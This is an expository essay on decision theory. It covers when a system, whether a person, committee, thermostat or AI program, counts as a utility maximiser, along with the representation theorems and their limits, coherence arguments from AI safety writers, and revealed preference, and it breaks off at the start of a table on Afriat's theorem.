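# When behaviour produced by many different mechanisms counts as utility maximisation

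## What it means to say that a system maximises utility

Decision theory is the study of how people, firms, animals and machines choose, and how they ought to choose. Its central model is the utility maximiser. A utility function assigns a number to each option, and the maximiser always takes an available option with the highest number. Economists apply the model to consumers and companies, biologists to foraging animals, and computer scientists to programs. In the modern theory, utility need not be pleasure or usefulness, and much of the debate about the model is over whether the numbers measure anything at all.

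The model can fit choosers whose internal workings do not resemble it. A committee decides by argument, bargaining and voting. A market settles on prices through thousands of separate trades. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, describes an animal that looks for food in many different ways, with different sensory inputs setting off different behaviour. He doubts that physiology would find anything that these episodes share with each other but not with behaviour unrelated to food. They belong together because the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. No part of such an animal needs to compute a utility, but an observer who saw only its choices might take them for the work of a single maximiser. The neutral word "system" covers whatever does the choosing, whether a person, colony, committee, market or program.

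### Preference, utility and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller choosing among holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff. She *prefers* Cardiff to Bangkok, in the weak sense, if she ranks Cardiff at least as high as Bangkok. Her preference is *strict* if she does not also rank Bangkok at least as high as Cardiff, in which case she takes Cardiff when offered both. She is *indifferent* if she ranks each city at least as high as the other, and she could then choose between them by tossing a coin.

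Saying that a system "ranks" its options is ambiguous. Thoma explains in *Decision Theory* that a preference may be a disposition to choose or a judgement about which option is more worth choosing. In a person the two can differ, as when someone judges the salad better but reaches for the cake. Markets and ant colonies don't make judgements in any ordinary sense, so their preferences have to be dispositions to choose, at least until someone shows that there is more to them.

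*Completeness* holds when, for any two options, the system ranks at least one as no worse than the other. The traveller has complete preferences over her three cities if she can rank every pair. Other pairs are harder to rank, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether anyone need be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. If preferences are judgements, a person may have none about that pair, but if they are dispositions to choose, completeness holds almost automatically, since a system that has to pick will pick something.

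*Transitivity* is the condition that if A is at least as preferred as B, and B as C, then A is at least as preferred as C. To satisfy it, a traveller who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam must rank Cardiff above Amsterdam. Suppose a buyer compares each pair of cars by whichever feature stands out in that pair. She prefers the second car to the first because it is faster, the third to the second because it is safer, and the first to the third because it is prettier. Her preferences form a cycle, although each comparison was sensible. This is one way a chooser can fail to look like a single maximiser when different mechanisms produce different comparisons.

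An *ordinal utility function* assigns numbers that rise with preference, for example 1 to Amsterdam, 2 to Bangkok and 3 to Cardiff. The numbers 1, 2 and 300 would represent the same preferences, because only their order matters. For the same reason, averaging ordinal utilities makes no sense. Suppose one pair of prizes has ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and another pair has 0 and 5. The first pair has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps all four prizes in the same order, but the second pair now has the higher average, 5 against 3.

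Choice under uncertainty therefore needs numbers whose spacing means something, and lotteries supply it. A *lottery* is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a known probability, such as a ticket with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. The *expected utility* of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

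If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, the ticket has expected utility 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. If the traveller values lotteries by their expected utility and is indifferent between the ticket and a guaranteed trip to Bangkok, then Bangkok also has utility 3/4. The end points are arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok moves to 4, which is still three quarters of the way up. The numbers also don't measure how much she would enjoy each trip. She may love Cardiff, or merely dislike it less than the other two.

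Choices or preferences are *coherent* if they fit a single utility function. Coherence is always relative to certain options and contexts. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, points out that a cold beer is good in the evening and bad first thing in the morning. Someone who chooses beer over coffee at night and coffee over beer at breakfast is incoherent if the options are just "beer" and "coffee", but coherent if the options include the time of day. A fine enough description of the options can make almost any set of choices coherent, so a claim of coherence means little unless the options are specified.

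### Three readings of the claim

Researchers who agree on all these definitions can still mean different things by "this system maximises utility". According to Okasha's *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2015), philosophers typically treat utilities as psychologically real, while economists typically treat them as mere representations of preference. Dietrich and List's *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2016) calls these positions mentalism and behaviourism, and illustrates them with Franz, who leaves his office to buy a cappuccino at Starbucks. A mentalist takes Franz's wish for coffee and his belief that the office has none to be real states that explain the walk, while a behaviourist takes talk of them to be a convenient way to redescribe what Franz does. Dennett's *True Believers* draws a similar contrast for beliefs. Whether someone has a certain belief may be an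 internal matter of fact, like whether she has a virus, or it may be like whether she has style.

A two-way split is too coarse for committees and ant colonies, because a description can help predict their behaviour without naming any internal state. Separating three claims is better.

In the weakest sense, a system is *representable as maximising*, meaning that some utility function fits its choices. This implies nothing about the mechanism that produces those choices. Moscati (2023), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, points out that in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's version of expected utility theory, the utility function plays no part in the decision. The chooser ranks the lotteries and takes the top one, and the theorist uses the function to summarise that ranking. Such a fit can require very little of a system's behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025),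 in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. Every path yields the same amount of cheese, so wandering at random maximises cheese as well as any other behaviour.

A system is *usefully described as maximising* if a utility function over options fixed in advance predicts new choices and is simpler than a list of the choices. The idea goes back to *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971), which calls a system intentional if an observer can explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Economists have long defended expected utility theory on similar grounds. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage, quoted by Moscati, wrote in 1948 that people "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utility", whether or not they actually do.

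MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, quantify the predictive half of this reading. In their simplest case, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor, with cheese to the left or the right, and moves one way. The measure starts from a candidate utility function, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. For each level of success a mouse could have, the model is the most random behaviour that reaches that level, which assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its competence. The score is how much better the best of these models predicts the actual mouse's moves than a coin toss does, based on the average logarithm of the probability given to those moves. For a mouse that goes to the cheese four times in five, this average is −0.50 for the best model and −0.69 for the coin toss, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that never misses scores 0.69, the maximum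 for one choice between two directions.

The mouse that errs one time in five is not a strict maximiser of cheese, but describing it as pursuing cheese still helps to predict what it does, so the description can be useful without fitting perfectly. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour would be just as predictable.

The strongest claim is that a system is *maximising by mechanism*, meaning that it contains an evaluation of options that causes its choices. The clearest model is the procedure that Moscati extracts from Daniel Bernoulli's theory of 1738. For each lottery on offer, the chooser finds the utility of each possible outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's probability and adds up the products. He then picks the lottery with the highest total. Thoma gives an example in which someone is deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat.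 She values a year on a seaworthy boat at 200, a year on a leaky one at 20, and a year at home at 100. She thinks there is a one-half chance that the boat is seaworthy, so she calculates a total of 110 for the boat and chooses it over staying at home.

Few people make many decisions this way, and Moscati argues that the procedure is too demanding for people to carry out even unconsciously. A cruder evaluation would also count, provided that it causes the choice, even if it is hard to find by examining the system's physical mechanism. Dietrich and List defend the reality of mental states but deny that brain processes are the proper explanation of economic behaviour.

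### A thermostat, a stone and a Go program

The thermostat is the standard example in this literature. In the intentional description that Bennett takes from Dennett, the thermostat closed its switch at noon because it perceived that the temperature was below 65 degrees and wanted it to be 65. McCarthy held in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that talking about a machine's beliefs and wants is sometimes correct, if done conservatively. How much we commit ourselves to by talking this way depends on how the talk is interpreted.

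A thermostat can be represented as maximising utility. We can define the utility of a room temperature as minus its distance from 65 degrees. Suppose the room is at 60, and heating would bring it to 62 while not heating would let it fall to 58. The two options have utilities of −3 and −7, and the thermostat heats, which is the option with the higher utility. The same function also fits its behaviour in a warm room.

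The function also predicts tomorrow's switching, and it is far shorter than a log of a winter's switchings, so the thermostat is usefully described as maximising, though only just. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares describing a system as a device, by a rule from inputs to outputs, with describing it as an agent, by the function it optimises. The comparison starts with even odds and adjusts them according to the observed behaviour. The thermostat is a borderline case because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting". The mouse score would not show how close the two descriptions are, because MacDermott and colleagues measure predictions against chance and not against a rival rule, so a perfectly regular thermostat would get full marks.

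An old-fashioned thermostat does not maximise by mechanism. A strip of two metals bends as it cools and closes a contact, which turns on the heating, but nothing in the device compares heating with not heating. Suppose an electrician wires the contact to an air conditioner by mistake, so that closing it cools the room. The strip will still close the contact as the room gets colder, whereas a device that worked out the effect of each setting and picked the better one would leave it open. Such a device could use a small processor to forecast the temperature under each setting and score the forecasts by their distance from 65 degrees. If both devices were correctly wired to a heater, they might switch at exactly the same moments through an ordinary winter.

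Other systems satisfy different combinations of the readings. A falling stone can be represented as maximising, but the description isn't useful, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves its parabolic path unexplained, while Newton's laws predict the path directly. Orseau and colleagues contrast the stone with the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The network maps a board position to a move without searching ahead, so it is as reactive as the thermostat. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal of its behaviour. It is harder to say whether the network also maximises by mechanism, because the numbers it produces for the legal moves could be called an evaluation or a very elaborate habit, and its record of wins doesn't show which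 description is right.

Rajcic and Søgaard would take this last difficulty much further. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and the same run is consistent with all three. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective, measurable property, and that a good score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Someone who claims only to have a useful description can accept this. The objection applies to inferring from a good fit that the system has a goal inside it. They think examining the system's internals doesn't remove the objection, because researchers who look for goals in a model's internal states still have to say which of several overlapping goals they have found.

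### The two questions

This raises two questions about systems made of many parts. The first is which parts, combined in which ways, produce choices that fit a single utility function. The parts may follow rules of thumb or have preferences of their own, and they may be combined by, for example, averaging, a vote, a veto or a contract. The car buyer's circular choices show that sensible parts do not guarantee such a fit.

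The other question is what an observer can infer about the cause of a system's choices from their coherence over some range of options. Dietrich and List see nothing wrong in principle with inferring hidden states from choices, since archaeologists infer the life of a society from broken pots. Thoma, in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, is more wary. She argues that treating preferences as mental causes requires controversial commitments, which fail to capture much unreflective choice and many choices that people make deliberately and for reasons. The two thermostats are the simplest example of the difficulty, because an observer could not tell from a winter's record of switching which of them was on the wall.

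## What the representation theorems prove

A representation theorem shows that preferences satisfy certain axioms if and only if a certain kind of utility function describes them. The axioms concern only how a system ranks its options, so they apply in the same way to a person, a committee or either of the two thermostats. The theorems differ mainly in the options they cover. Some cover plain options such as cities, some cover lotteries with known probabilities, and others cover acts whose results depend on facts the system is unsure of.

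### Plain options

Preferences over a finite list of options have an ordinal utility function if and only if they are complete and transitive. The "only if" part holds because, of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, and "at least as large as" is transitive, so preferences that follow a set of numbers have both properties.

To prove the other half, we construct the numbers by counting. Give each option a score equal to the number of options on the list that the system ranks no higher than it, including the option itself. If a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, Cardiff scores 3, Bangkok 2 and Amsterdam 1. To see that this always works, take any two options. By completeness, the system ranks one of them, X, at least as high as the other, Y. By transitivity, it also ranks X at least as high as every option counted in Y's score, so X's score cannot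 be lower than Y's. If the system strictly prefers X, then X's score is higher, because it also counts X itself, which Y's score does not.

The method goes wrong if either axiom fails. The buyer whose preferences among three cars run in a circle ranks each car at least as high as itself and one other, so every car scores 2. Equal scores represent indifference, but she strictly prefers one car in every pair. A traveller might prefer Cardiff to Bangkok but be unable to compare either with Amsterdam. Cardiff then scores 2 and the others score 1, which wrongly implies that she is indifferent between Amsterdam and Bangkok and prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam.

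The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the result "should not be too surprising", since complete and transitive preferences already rank the options. The scores only show each option's place in that ranking.

Dean's *Utility Maximization 2* shows that a utility function still exists when there are infinitely many options, provided they can be listed as a first, a second and so on. We take the options one at a time and give each a number that ranks it correctly against those already numbered. This is always possible because there is another number between any two different numbers.

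Completeness and transitivity do not guarantee a utility function when the options form a continuum. Suppose a jobseeker always takes the higher salary, and considers the office only when two salaries are equal. Her preferences are *lexicographic*, like the order of words in a dictionary. They are complete and transitive, but if a salary can be any real number, no utility function fits them. Dean proves this by contradiction. If a utility function did fit, then at each salary the job with the good office would have a higher utility than the job with the bad office, which leaves an interval between the two utilities. The intervals for different salaries could not overlap, because a higher salary with a bad office still beats a lower salary with a good one. Every interval contains a fraction, so each salary would have a fraction of its own. This is impossible, because there are more real numbers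 than fractions.

Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, points out that finance textbooks wrongly claim that completeness and transitivity guarantee a utility function even over a continuum. He adds that replacing the single number with a list of numbers, compared in dictionary order, does not always help. The lack of a utility function over a continuum has little practical effect on real choosers, though. Actual salaries come in whole pence and have some upper limit, so the jobseeker faces a finite list, and the counting method gives her a utility function that is consistent with her tie-breaking rule.

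### Lotteries

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the standard theorem for lotteries in 1944. It covers all the lotteries over a finite set of outcomes, including lotteries whose prizes are tickets for other lotteries. It treats a lottery of this compound kind as the same option as a simple lottery with the same overall chances. Preferences over these lotteries fit an expected utility function if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Two of them are completeness and transitivity, applied to lotteries. The other two are:

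- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, then there is some probability p for which "A with probability p, otherwise C" is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: the system's preference between A and B is also its preference between "A with probability p, otherwise C" and "B with probability p, otherwise C", whatever C may be.

Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that no chance of them, however small, is worth taking. Many people say they would not risk their lives for $10 at any odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, despite the tiny chance of being hit by a car.

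The proof builds the utility function by calibration, measuring each outcome against lotteries between the best and worst outcomes. Suppose the best outcome is £100, with a utility of 1, and the worst is £0, with a utility of 0. By Continuity, some lottery between £100 and £0 is exactly as good as a sure £40. If that lottery gives a 0.6 chance of £100, then £40 has a utility of 0.6.

Suppose a lottery gives a half chance of £40 and nothing otherwise. By Independence, we can replace the £40 with a ticket for a 0.6 chance of £100 without changing the lottery's rank. The result is a half chance of a 0.6 chance of £100, which is a 0.3 chance of £100. Independence also implies that the system prefers a larger chance of the same prize to a smaller one, so by Transitivity it prefers a 0.35 chance of £100 to the half chance of £40.

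The same substitution works for any lottery. When we replace each prize with its equivalent ticket, the prize adds its probability times its utility to the overall chance of £100. That overall chance is the lottery's expected utility, and the system finds the lottery exactly as good as a single ticket with that chance of £100. A lottery with a higher average payout can have a lower expected utility. A half chance of £100 pays £50 on average, but this system prefers a sure £40, which it finds as good as a 0.6 chance of £100.

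The utilities are unique up to scale and origin. As with the traveller's cities, we can choose the numbers for the two end points freely, but these then fix all the others. Squaring the utilities would keep the three prizes in order, but £40 would drop from 0.6 to 0.36, below the 0.5 for a half chance of £100. Because the end points are arbitrary for each chooser, the theorem gives no common scale for adding the utilities of several people, or of several parts of one system.

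### Acts with unknown probabilities

In most choices, the probabilities aren't given. Leonard Savage's theorem, from *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), derives probabilities as well as utilities from preferences. It begins with *states*, which are ways the world might be, and *outcomes*, which are what the chooser cares about. An *act* assigns an outcome to each state. For example, strolling without an umbrella assigns "very comfortable stroll" to dry weather and "miserable wet stroll" to rain, while taking the umbrella assigns "comfortable stroll" to both.

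If someone would rather win a prize in the event of rain than win the same prize in the event of dry weather, it is natural to infer that she thinks rain more likely. Savage turned this inference into a definition of comparative belief. His axioms are there to make the definition work. Besides completeness and transitivity, he requires that:

- where two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states make no difference to the preference between them;
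- learning which state is actual does not change the ranking of outcomes;
- the event on which the chooser would rather stake a prize does not depend on what the prize is;
- she is not indifferent between all acts;
- she can divide the states so finely that changing an act's outcome in any one part does not reverse a strict preference.

The last condition turns comparisons into numbers. Suppose she regards 100 raffle tickets as equally likely to win. If she is indifferent between staking a prize on rain and staking it on the first 30 tickets, then her probability for rain is 0.3. Savage proved that preferences satisfying his axioms fix a single probability function P and a utility function u that is unique up to scale and origin. The chooser ranks each act f by its expected utility:

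U(f) = P(s₁)u(f(s₁)) + P(s₂)u(f(s₂)) + …

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the states, and f(s₁) is the outcome of act f in state s₁.

Savage's theorem requires preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, including one that yields a miserable wet stroll in dry weather. Nobody can perform that act, so an observer who records only choices will never see what the chooser does when it is an option. Elliott (2017) points out in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction* that Savage's probability function applies only to sets of states. It gives no probability to the chooser taking her umbrella or having a comfortable stroll, although she may well have views about both.

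### What the theorems leave open

All of these results link one description of preferences to another. They would still be true if no system had ever satisfied the axioms, and people often don't. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known counterexample in the early 1950s. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the four lotteries pay as follows:

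| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 because L2 has a guaranteed payoff. They also prefer L3 to L4, because both may well pay nothing and L3 has the bigger prize. But L1 and L2 pay the same amount on tickets 35–100, and so do L3 and L4. Independence requires people to ignore those tickets, and without them L1 is the same as L3 and L2 is the same as L4. If $0 has utility 0, preferring L2 to L1 requires 0.34u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33u($2,500), while preferring L3 to L4 requires it to be smaller.

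So no expected utility function over amounts of money fits both preferences. An ordinal utility function over the four lotteries might still fit them. Someone who ranks the lotteries L2, L1, L3, L4 has complete and transitive preferences, and we could give the lotteries utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in that order. Whether her choices are coherent depends on whether we assign utilities to whole lotteries or to amounts of money.

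Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, give a more ordinary example. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not on a $2,295 computer. We could keep the theory by adding the pleasure of a bargain to the outcomes. But if utility has to include every impulse and habit, they argue, it is just what is left of preference after we factor out belief. The axioms may still be good standards for choice, as money-pump arguments try to show, but that wouldn't mean that anyone meets them.

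The fact that a system satisfies the axioms does not show that it contains the probabilities and utilities the theorem assigns to it. Meacham and Weisberg observe that a bank's cash machine can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, though it is not one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes is a perfect expected utility maximiser until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and believes that a certain plan would do it, but he still prefers and chooses the plan that keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, although they no longer match his beliefs and desires.

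### Different numbers for the same choices

Savage's probabilities are unique only if we assume that the chooser maximises expected utility. Lyle Zynda showed in 2000 that with another rule, other numbers for belief fit the same preferences. His alternative replaces each probability P(E) with

b(E) = 9P(E) + 1

An impossible event then has b = 1 and a certain event has b = 10. The numbers b are not probabilities, because adding b for two mutually exclusive events doesn't give b for "one or the other". To compensate, the value of an act is now the sum of b(E)u(x) − u(x) over its possible outcomes x, where E is the event in which the act yields x.

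Suppose a walker's probability for rain is 0.3, and her utilities are 10 for a very comfortable stroll, 6 for a comfortable one and 0 for a miserable one. Going without an umbrella has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and taking one has an expected utility of 6, so she leaves it at home. On Zynda's scale, her degree of belief is 7.3 for dry weather, 3.7 for rain and 10 for a certainty. Going without is worth (7.3 × 10 − 10) + (3.7 × 0 − 0) = 63. Taking the umbrella makes a comfortable stroll certain, so it is worth 10 × 6 − 6 = 54. Both totals are nine times the expected utility. The same is true of every act, so both methods always lead to the same choice.

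*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues that this is the same theory of her mind in different notation. We normally measure length on a scale where a rod's length is the sum of the lengths of its parts. We could instead use a scale where we multiply the lengths of the parts, and rewrite the laws of physics to match, without changing any facts about rods. Zynda's numbers and rule are related to the usual ones in the same way.

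That reply does not work for every alternative. The paper also describes representations in which the utility of an outcome depends on the state in which it occurs. Suppose the walker's probability for rain is 0.6 instead of 0.3. To compensate, we halve the utilities of outcomes in the rain and multiply those in dry weather by 1.75. Going without an umbrella is worth 0.4 × 17.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 7, and taking it is worth 0.4 × 10.5 + 0.6 × 3 = 6, as before. This walker believes it will probably rain, whereas the original walker believed it probably would not. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* accepts that this is a real psychological difference, and no choice between acts will reveal it. Savage's theorem gives 0.3 as the probability of rain only because it assumes that a given outcome has the same utility in every state.

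Zynda responded by treating as real only what all such representations have in common. He concluded that beliefs only rank events by likelihood, so the walker thinks one event more likely than another, but there is no fact about how much more. Meacham and Weisberg think this leaves out too much. Someone choosing whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien will hardly hesitate, but she may have to think about whether to stake it on Bush or on Dick Cheney being one. She seems to hesitate less over the first choice because the difference in her confidence is larger.

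### Can preferences be the foundation?

Many philosophers have used the theorems as foundations for decision theory. Some use them to say what degrees of belief and utilities are, and others to argue that a rational person must have beliefs that obey the laws of probability and must maximise expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg argue that the theorems can't support either use. Both uses require that the probability and utility functions that fit a person's preferences also describe her beliefs and desires, and the theorems don't prove this.

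If the bridge is an empirical claim about people, the evidence is against it. People violate the axioms, and rival theories such as cumulative prospect theory predict their choices better. A defender could claim instead that the functions would describe people if they satisfied the axioms, but no one has evidence about such people, who might satisfy the axioms in any number of ways. If the bridge is a definition, evidence can't refute it, but it also gives no guidance. Anyone who satisfies the axioms already maximises expected utility by definition, so telling her to maximise it gives her nothing further to do.

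This gap also matters for the normative argument. Meacham and Weisberg describe Jones, who prefers to pour the whisky in front of him down the sink, and does so, even though drinking it has the highest expected utility for him. His preferences may fit a different utility function, such as that of someone who disapproves of drinking. If so, they satisfy every axiom, but Jones still fails to do what would best satisfy his actual desires.

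David Christensen tried to fill the gap with the norm that someone more confident in one event than in another ought to prefer to stake a prize on the first. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this norm cannot single out probabilities. For example, the formula 1/(1 − p) − 2 turns probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 0.75 into −1, 0 and 2. The order is unchanged, so someone following the norm would prefer the same bets with either set of numbers.

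Another reply is what Elliott calls preference functionalism, the view that we can characterise degrees of belief largely in terms of preferences. This view can accept that beliefs are real, but it holds that part of what makes a state a belief is the pattern of preferences it typically produces. A functionalist could therefore reject the story about Holmes by arguing that a state that makes him protect Irene Adler whenever he can is not a desire to endanger her. Meacham and Weisberg would regard this as one more assumption that the theorem does not supply. Beliefs also interact with fear, perception and memory. For example, many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would still leave the room to avoid one. In *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, Elliott agrees that preferences can't fully characterise beliefs, because they leave out how beliefs respond to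 evidence.

Meacham and Weisberg have a good case against using the theorems to infer what a system believes and desires, but it does not count against the weaker claim that the system is representable as maximising. They say that the theorem is beside the point for "as if" claims, since such claims only repeat that the preferences satisfy the axioms. That is fair if the aim is to justify the axioms, but it understates the theorems' value as tools of measurement. In the calibration example, one indifference between £40 and a lottery determined how the system must rank every other lottery over the same three prizes, provided that it satisfies the axioms. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, complains that decision theorists have seldom separated measuring belief and desire from justifying claims about them. Frank Ramsey, who sketched a theorem like Savage's in 1926, did not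 expect great precision from such measurements. He left out some details because working them out would be like calculating to seven decimal places "a result only valid to two".

Expected utility can also be justified without starting from preferences. Easwaran (2014) notes in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* that naive applications of decision theory start with probabilities and utilities and use them to evaluate acts, while the usual justifications start with preferences and derive probabilities and utilities from them. He defends a version of the naive approach that takes as basic the rule that one should prefer an act that dominates another, then adds conditions under which one should be indifferent between two acts.

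A fair coin shows how such an argument can work. Act A pays £10 on heads and £1 on tails, while act B pays nothing on heads and £10 on tails. Neither act pays more on both outcomes. But if swapping an act's heads and tails payouts doesn't change its value, B is as good as an act that pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails. A dominates that act, since it pays the same on heads and £1 more on tails, so A is better than B.

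Easwaran's theory reproduces all the verdicts of expected utility theory and also gives some verdicts where expected utilities are infinite or undefined. But it needs similarly strong assumptions, and it is most useful to someone who already knows the probabilities and utilities. An observer who has only a record of choices still has to infer them.

Elliott's theorem for irrational agents still starts from preferences but places much weaker conditions on them. It covers people who make logical mistakes, whose degrees of belief do not obey the laws of probability, and who maximise expected utility only for a limited class of gambles. It can cover them because its axioms apply only to a fragment of a person's preferences, and the probabilities and utilities are derived from that fragment. Elliott acknowledges that this makes the theorem less useful for explaining and predicting the person's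 other preferences. Someone could satisfy all of its axioms and still choose incoherently among options outside the fragment.

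## When the claim of utility maximisation can be tested

The representation theorems take a set of options as given. If an observer can choose the options after watching a system, she can find a utility function that fits whatever it did. The claim that it maximises utility can then never be false, so she learns nothing about the system from it.

### A utility function for any behaviour

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave a recipe for constructing such a function. A *history* is everything that has happened to a system so far, including its own past actions. For each history h and each action a that the system could take next, let

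U(h, a) = 1 if the system would do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

The system's total utility is the sum of these scores over time. The system scores 1 at every step, the most any action can score. Suppose a faulty robot twitches its left arm, then its right arm twice, then its left arm again. It scores 4 out of 4, and any other sequence of actions would score less.

The recipe needs a small correction for systems whose actions affect how long they last. If the robot's third twitch breaks it, its total is only 3. If it kept still at the third step instead, it would score 0 for that step, but it could then twitch as usual for ten more steps and reach a total of 12. We can fix this by scoring 0 for every step after the first departure from what the system would do.

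None of this conflicts with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Here the options are entire histories, and only one of them happens. We can rank that one above all the others without breaking Transitivity, and if nobody offers the robot any lotteries, its behaviour can't violate Continuity or Independence either. But the utility function contains nothing except the behaviour, so we would have to know what tomorrow's twitches will be before we could work out their utility.

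Shah was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent to us, because strong optimisation should remove any incoherence that leads to plainly bad results. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo asks what the options would have to be for Yudkowsky's claim to have any content. His example is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. She has spent $150 and is back where she started. If the options are whole histories, she is still coherent, because she may prefer the round trip to keeping her $150.

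The traveller looks incoherent if the options are *states* of the world at a single moment. Each state then has a fixed utility, and the value of moving to a state is its utility plus the expected value of the best course of action from there. Her three payments imply that she values San Jose more than San Francisco, Berkeley more than San Jose, and San Francisco more than Berkeley.

However, Ngo points out that this definition excludes some sensible aims. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. No snapshot of the world shows whether she has succeeded, because the records of earlier years may be lost or forged. People also never return to exactly the same state. The traveller comes home slightly older and with memories of San Jose. If an observer counts every such detail, the traveller never faces the same options twice, so again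 no series of choices can show that she is incoherent.

In everyday life we ignore such details. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we take this as evidence of incoherence, even though accepting the second offer leaves her with both an ice cream and a memory of refusing one. But no theorem determines which details to ignore. Even if something pushes incoherent systems towards coherence, we still have to decide which options they should become coherent about. Ngo concludes that formal coherence is a poor predictor of real behaviour and prefers Shah's looser idea of "goal-directedness", which is explicitly subjective. He later said he was no longer confident in his two definitions, though he stood by the broad argument.

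### What gives the claim content

Ngo's conclusion is too pessimistic for some domains. An observer uses judgement to decide which details to ignore, but the description she then gives of the system can still turn out to be wrong.

One way to exclude Shah's function is to require that a utility function help with prediction. Two computer programs could predict the faulty robot's movements. One would contain a list of its twitches. The other would contain a model of the world and a utility function that gives 1 to the consequences of those twitches and 0 to everything else, and it would work out which movements maximise this function. The second program would be longer and slower, and its predictions would be no better. For AlphaGo's policy network, by contrast, the goal of winning was the simpler description.

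This resembles the comparison between agents and devices that Orseau and colleagues applied to the thermostat. But the best description for one observer may not be the best for another. Someone who knows nothing about computers may predict her laptop best by supposing that it wants things, but this reflects her ignorance. An engineer would do better with a mechanical description. To learn about the laptop from the comparison, we have to include the engineer's description too.

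We can also ask whether a description fits a bacterium but not a rock. Shah's function fits both. Suppose instead we describe an *E. coli* bacterium as choosing between swimming straight on and tumbling into a new direction, and as preferring higher concentrations of sugar. This predicts that it will tumble less often while swimming towards sugar, and that it will change course if we move the sugar. If it swam the same way wherever the sugar was, we would have to give up the description. The description fails for rocks, because moving the sugar doesn't affect them.

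We can test the description of the bacterium as a utility maximiser because we fixed the options before watching it and because some ways of swimming would count against the description. The description also predicts what the bacterium will do when we put sugar in new places. These features depend on each other, since new choices can refute a prediction only if the observer isn't allowed to redefine the options afterwards.

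### What spending reveals

Spending under a budget is the best-studied domain that meets these conditions. The chooser's income and the prices she faces are known, and her options are *bundles*, lists of how much she buys of each good.

Suppose a shopper has £12 a week to spend on rice and beans. In week 1, rice costs £1 a kilo and beans cost £2. In week 2, the prices are swapped. We assume that she always prefers more food to less, so she spends all her money. Without such an assumption, a utility function that gave every bundle the same number would fit any purchases.

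One bundle is *revealed preferred* to another if a shopper bought it when she could have afforded the other. It is *strictly* revealed preferred if the other would have cost less than she spent. She could then have bought the other bundle and some extra food, which would have been better than what she bought if the two bundles were equally good.

The *weak axiom of revealed preference* rules out contradictions between two purchases. If one bundle is revealed preferred to another, the other must not be strictly revealed preferred to it. Suppose the shopper buys 2 kilos of rice and 5 of beans in week 1, then 5 kilos of rice and 2 of beans in week 2. Each bundle costs £12 when she buys it, but would have cost £9 in the other week. So each week she passed up the other bundle even though it was £3 cheaper. No utility function that favours more food over less can fit both purchases.

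We could still claim that she maximises utility by treating rice in week 2 as a different good from rice in week 1. This is Shah's method on a small scale, and it would make any other pair of purchases fit the claim just as well. If her tastes really did change between the weeks, the observer should say so and predict what she will buy in week 3.

### Afriat's theorem

Comparing purchases two at a time does not catch every contradiction. Suppose someone has £2 a day to spend on drinks and makes these purchases:

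| Day | Price of tea | Price of coffee | Price of juice | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
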